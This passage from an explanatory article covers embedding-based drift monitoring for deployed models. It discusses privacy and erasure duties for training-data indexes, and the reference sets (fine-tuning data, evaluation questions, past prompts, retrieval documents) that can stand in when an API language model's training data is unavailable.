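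A separate, general-purpose embedding model avoids most of this work, because after retraining the deployed model, the team only has to add the new training examples to the index. If the embedding model changes, the team still has to rebuild everything.

### Personal data in the index

An index keeps training data in daily use long after training ends, which creates privacy duties if the data is about people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations shouldn't keep personal data for longer than they need it, and people can often have their data erased. Replacing a text with its embedding doesn't make it anonymous, because someone with the embedding can sometimes reconstruct much of the text.

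To erase someone's data, the team has to find every copy, which can include the original record, its embedding, older versions of the index, backups and any saved displays of neighbours. Some indexes hide a deleted entry but keep its data until the next rebuild, so the team should also rebuild them on a schedule. Search results stored for other inputs may still contain the deleted example's identifier. Logged live inputs may also have to be erased, and Fiddler AI provides a guide to deleting them from its platform.

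Neighbour displays also create a privacy risk, because a reviewer checking one patient's X-ray, for example, sees another patient's X-ray too. The team can remove names and other identifying details, and limit who can open the full record.

A monitor such as D3M avoids these problems by keeping no training data. Cluster counts are a compromise, since they require only the centres and the baseline shares, but a centre can still reveal personal data if its cluster contains one or two people. With either method, reviewers cannot look at the nearest training examples.

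### When the training data is unavailable

A company that uses a language model through a provider's programming interface (API) usually can't search the model's training data. Fiddler AI's *How to Monitor LLMOps Performance with Drift Monitoring* lists several ways that companies use these models, including writing detailed prompts, retrieving documents to add to a prompt and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the company's own examples. In each case, the company has some data it can use as a reference set, but distances are then measured from that data instead of the model's original training data.

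| Reference set | What a large distance means | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The prompt is unlike the examples used to adapt the model | Whether the original training covered it |
| Evaluation questions | The company hasn't tested the model on prompts like this | Whether the answer is wrong |
| Past prompts | Users are asking about something new | Whether the model answered the earlier prompts well |
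| Documents for retrieval | The document collection may not cover the question | Whether a nearby document contains the answer |

Evaluation questions are especially useful because the company knows how well the model answered them. Suppose the model gets 90% of all the questions right but only four of the ten nearest to a new prompt. The model is bad at this kind of question, so the small distance between the prompt and those ten questions isn't reassuring.

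Past prompts are plentiful and show what real users ask. Voxel51 suggests taking the baseline from a period when the system was working well. Someone has to check the answers from that period, or a common mistake becomes part of the baseline. Prompts can also contain personal data, so the same deletion duties apply.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Monitor embedding drift for LLMs deployed from Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2024), a repost of an AWS tutorial, uses documents as the reference set. It groups their embeddings into clusters, measures each prompt's distance from the centre of its cluster and tracks the average over time. In its example, the average fell, which suggests that the documents had become a better match for users' questions. A system that retrieves documents already searches for the ones nearest to each prompt, so it could log those distances. It would need to calibrate them on questions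 that the documents are known to answer, because questions and documents are written differently.

With all of these substitutes, the embeddings usually come from a separate model, because providers rarely reveal the internal embeddings of the model that writes the answers. The distances therefore measure how unusual an input is in the embedding model's space, which may not match how difficult it is for the language model.

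They also stay the same if the provider changes the language model behind the API, even though the answers may get worse. To detect a decline, the company has to check the answers directly, for instance by running the same evaluation questions every week. AWS's replacement for Model Monitor includes a template that scores language models' answers for safety, relevance and fluency. *Amazon SageMaker AI Announces New observability capability For Inference Endpoints* (2026) describes an AWS monitoring feature that tracks speed and hardware instead, so its charts could stay the same while a model's answers get worse.
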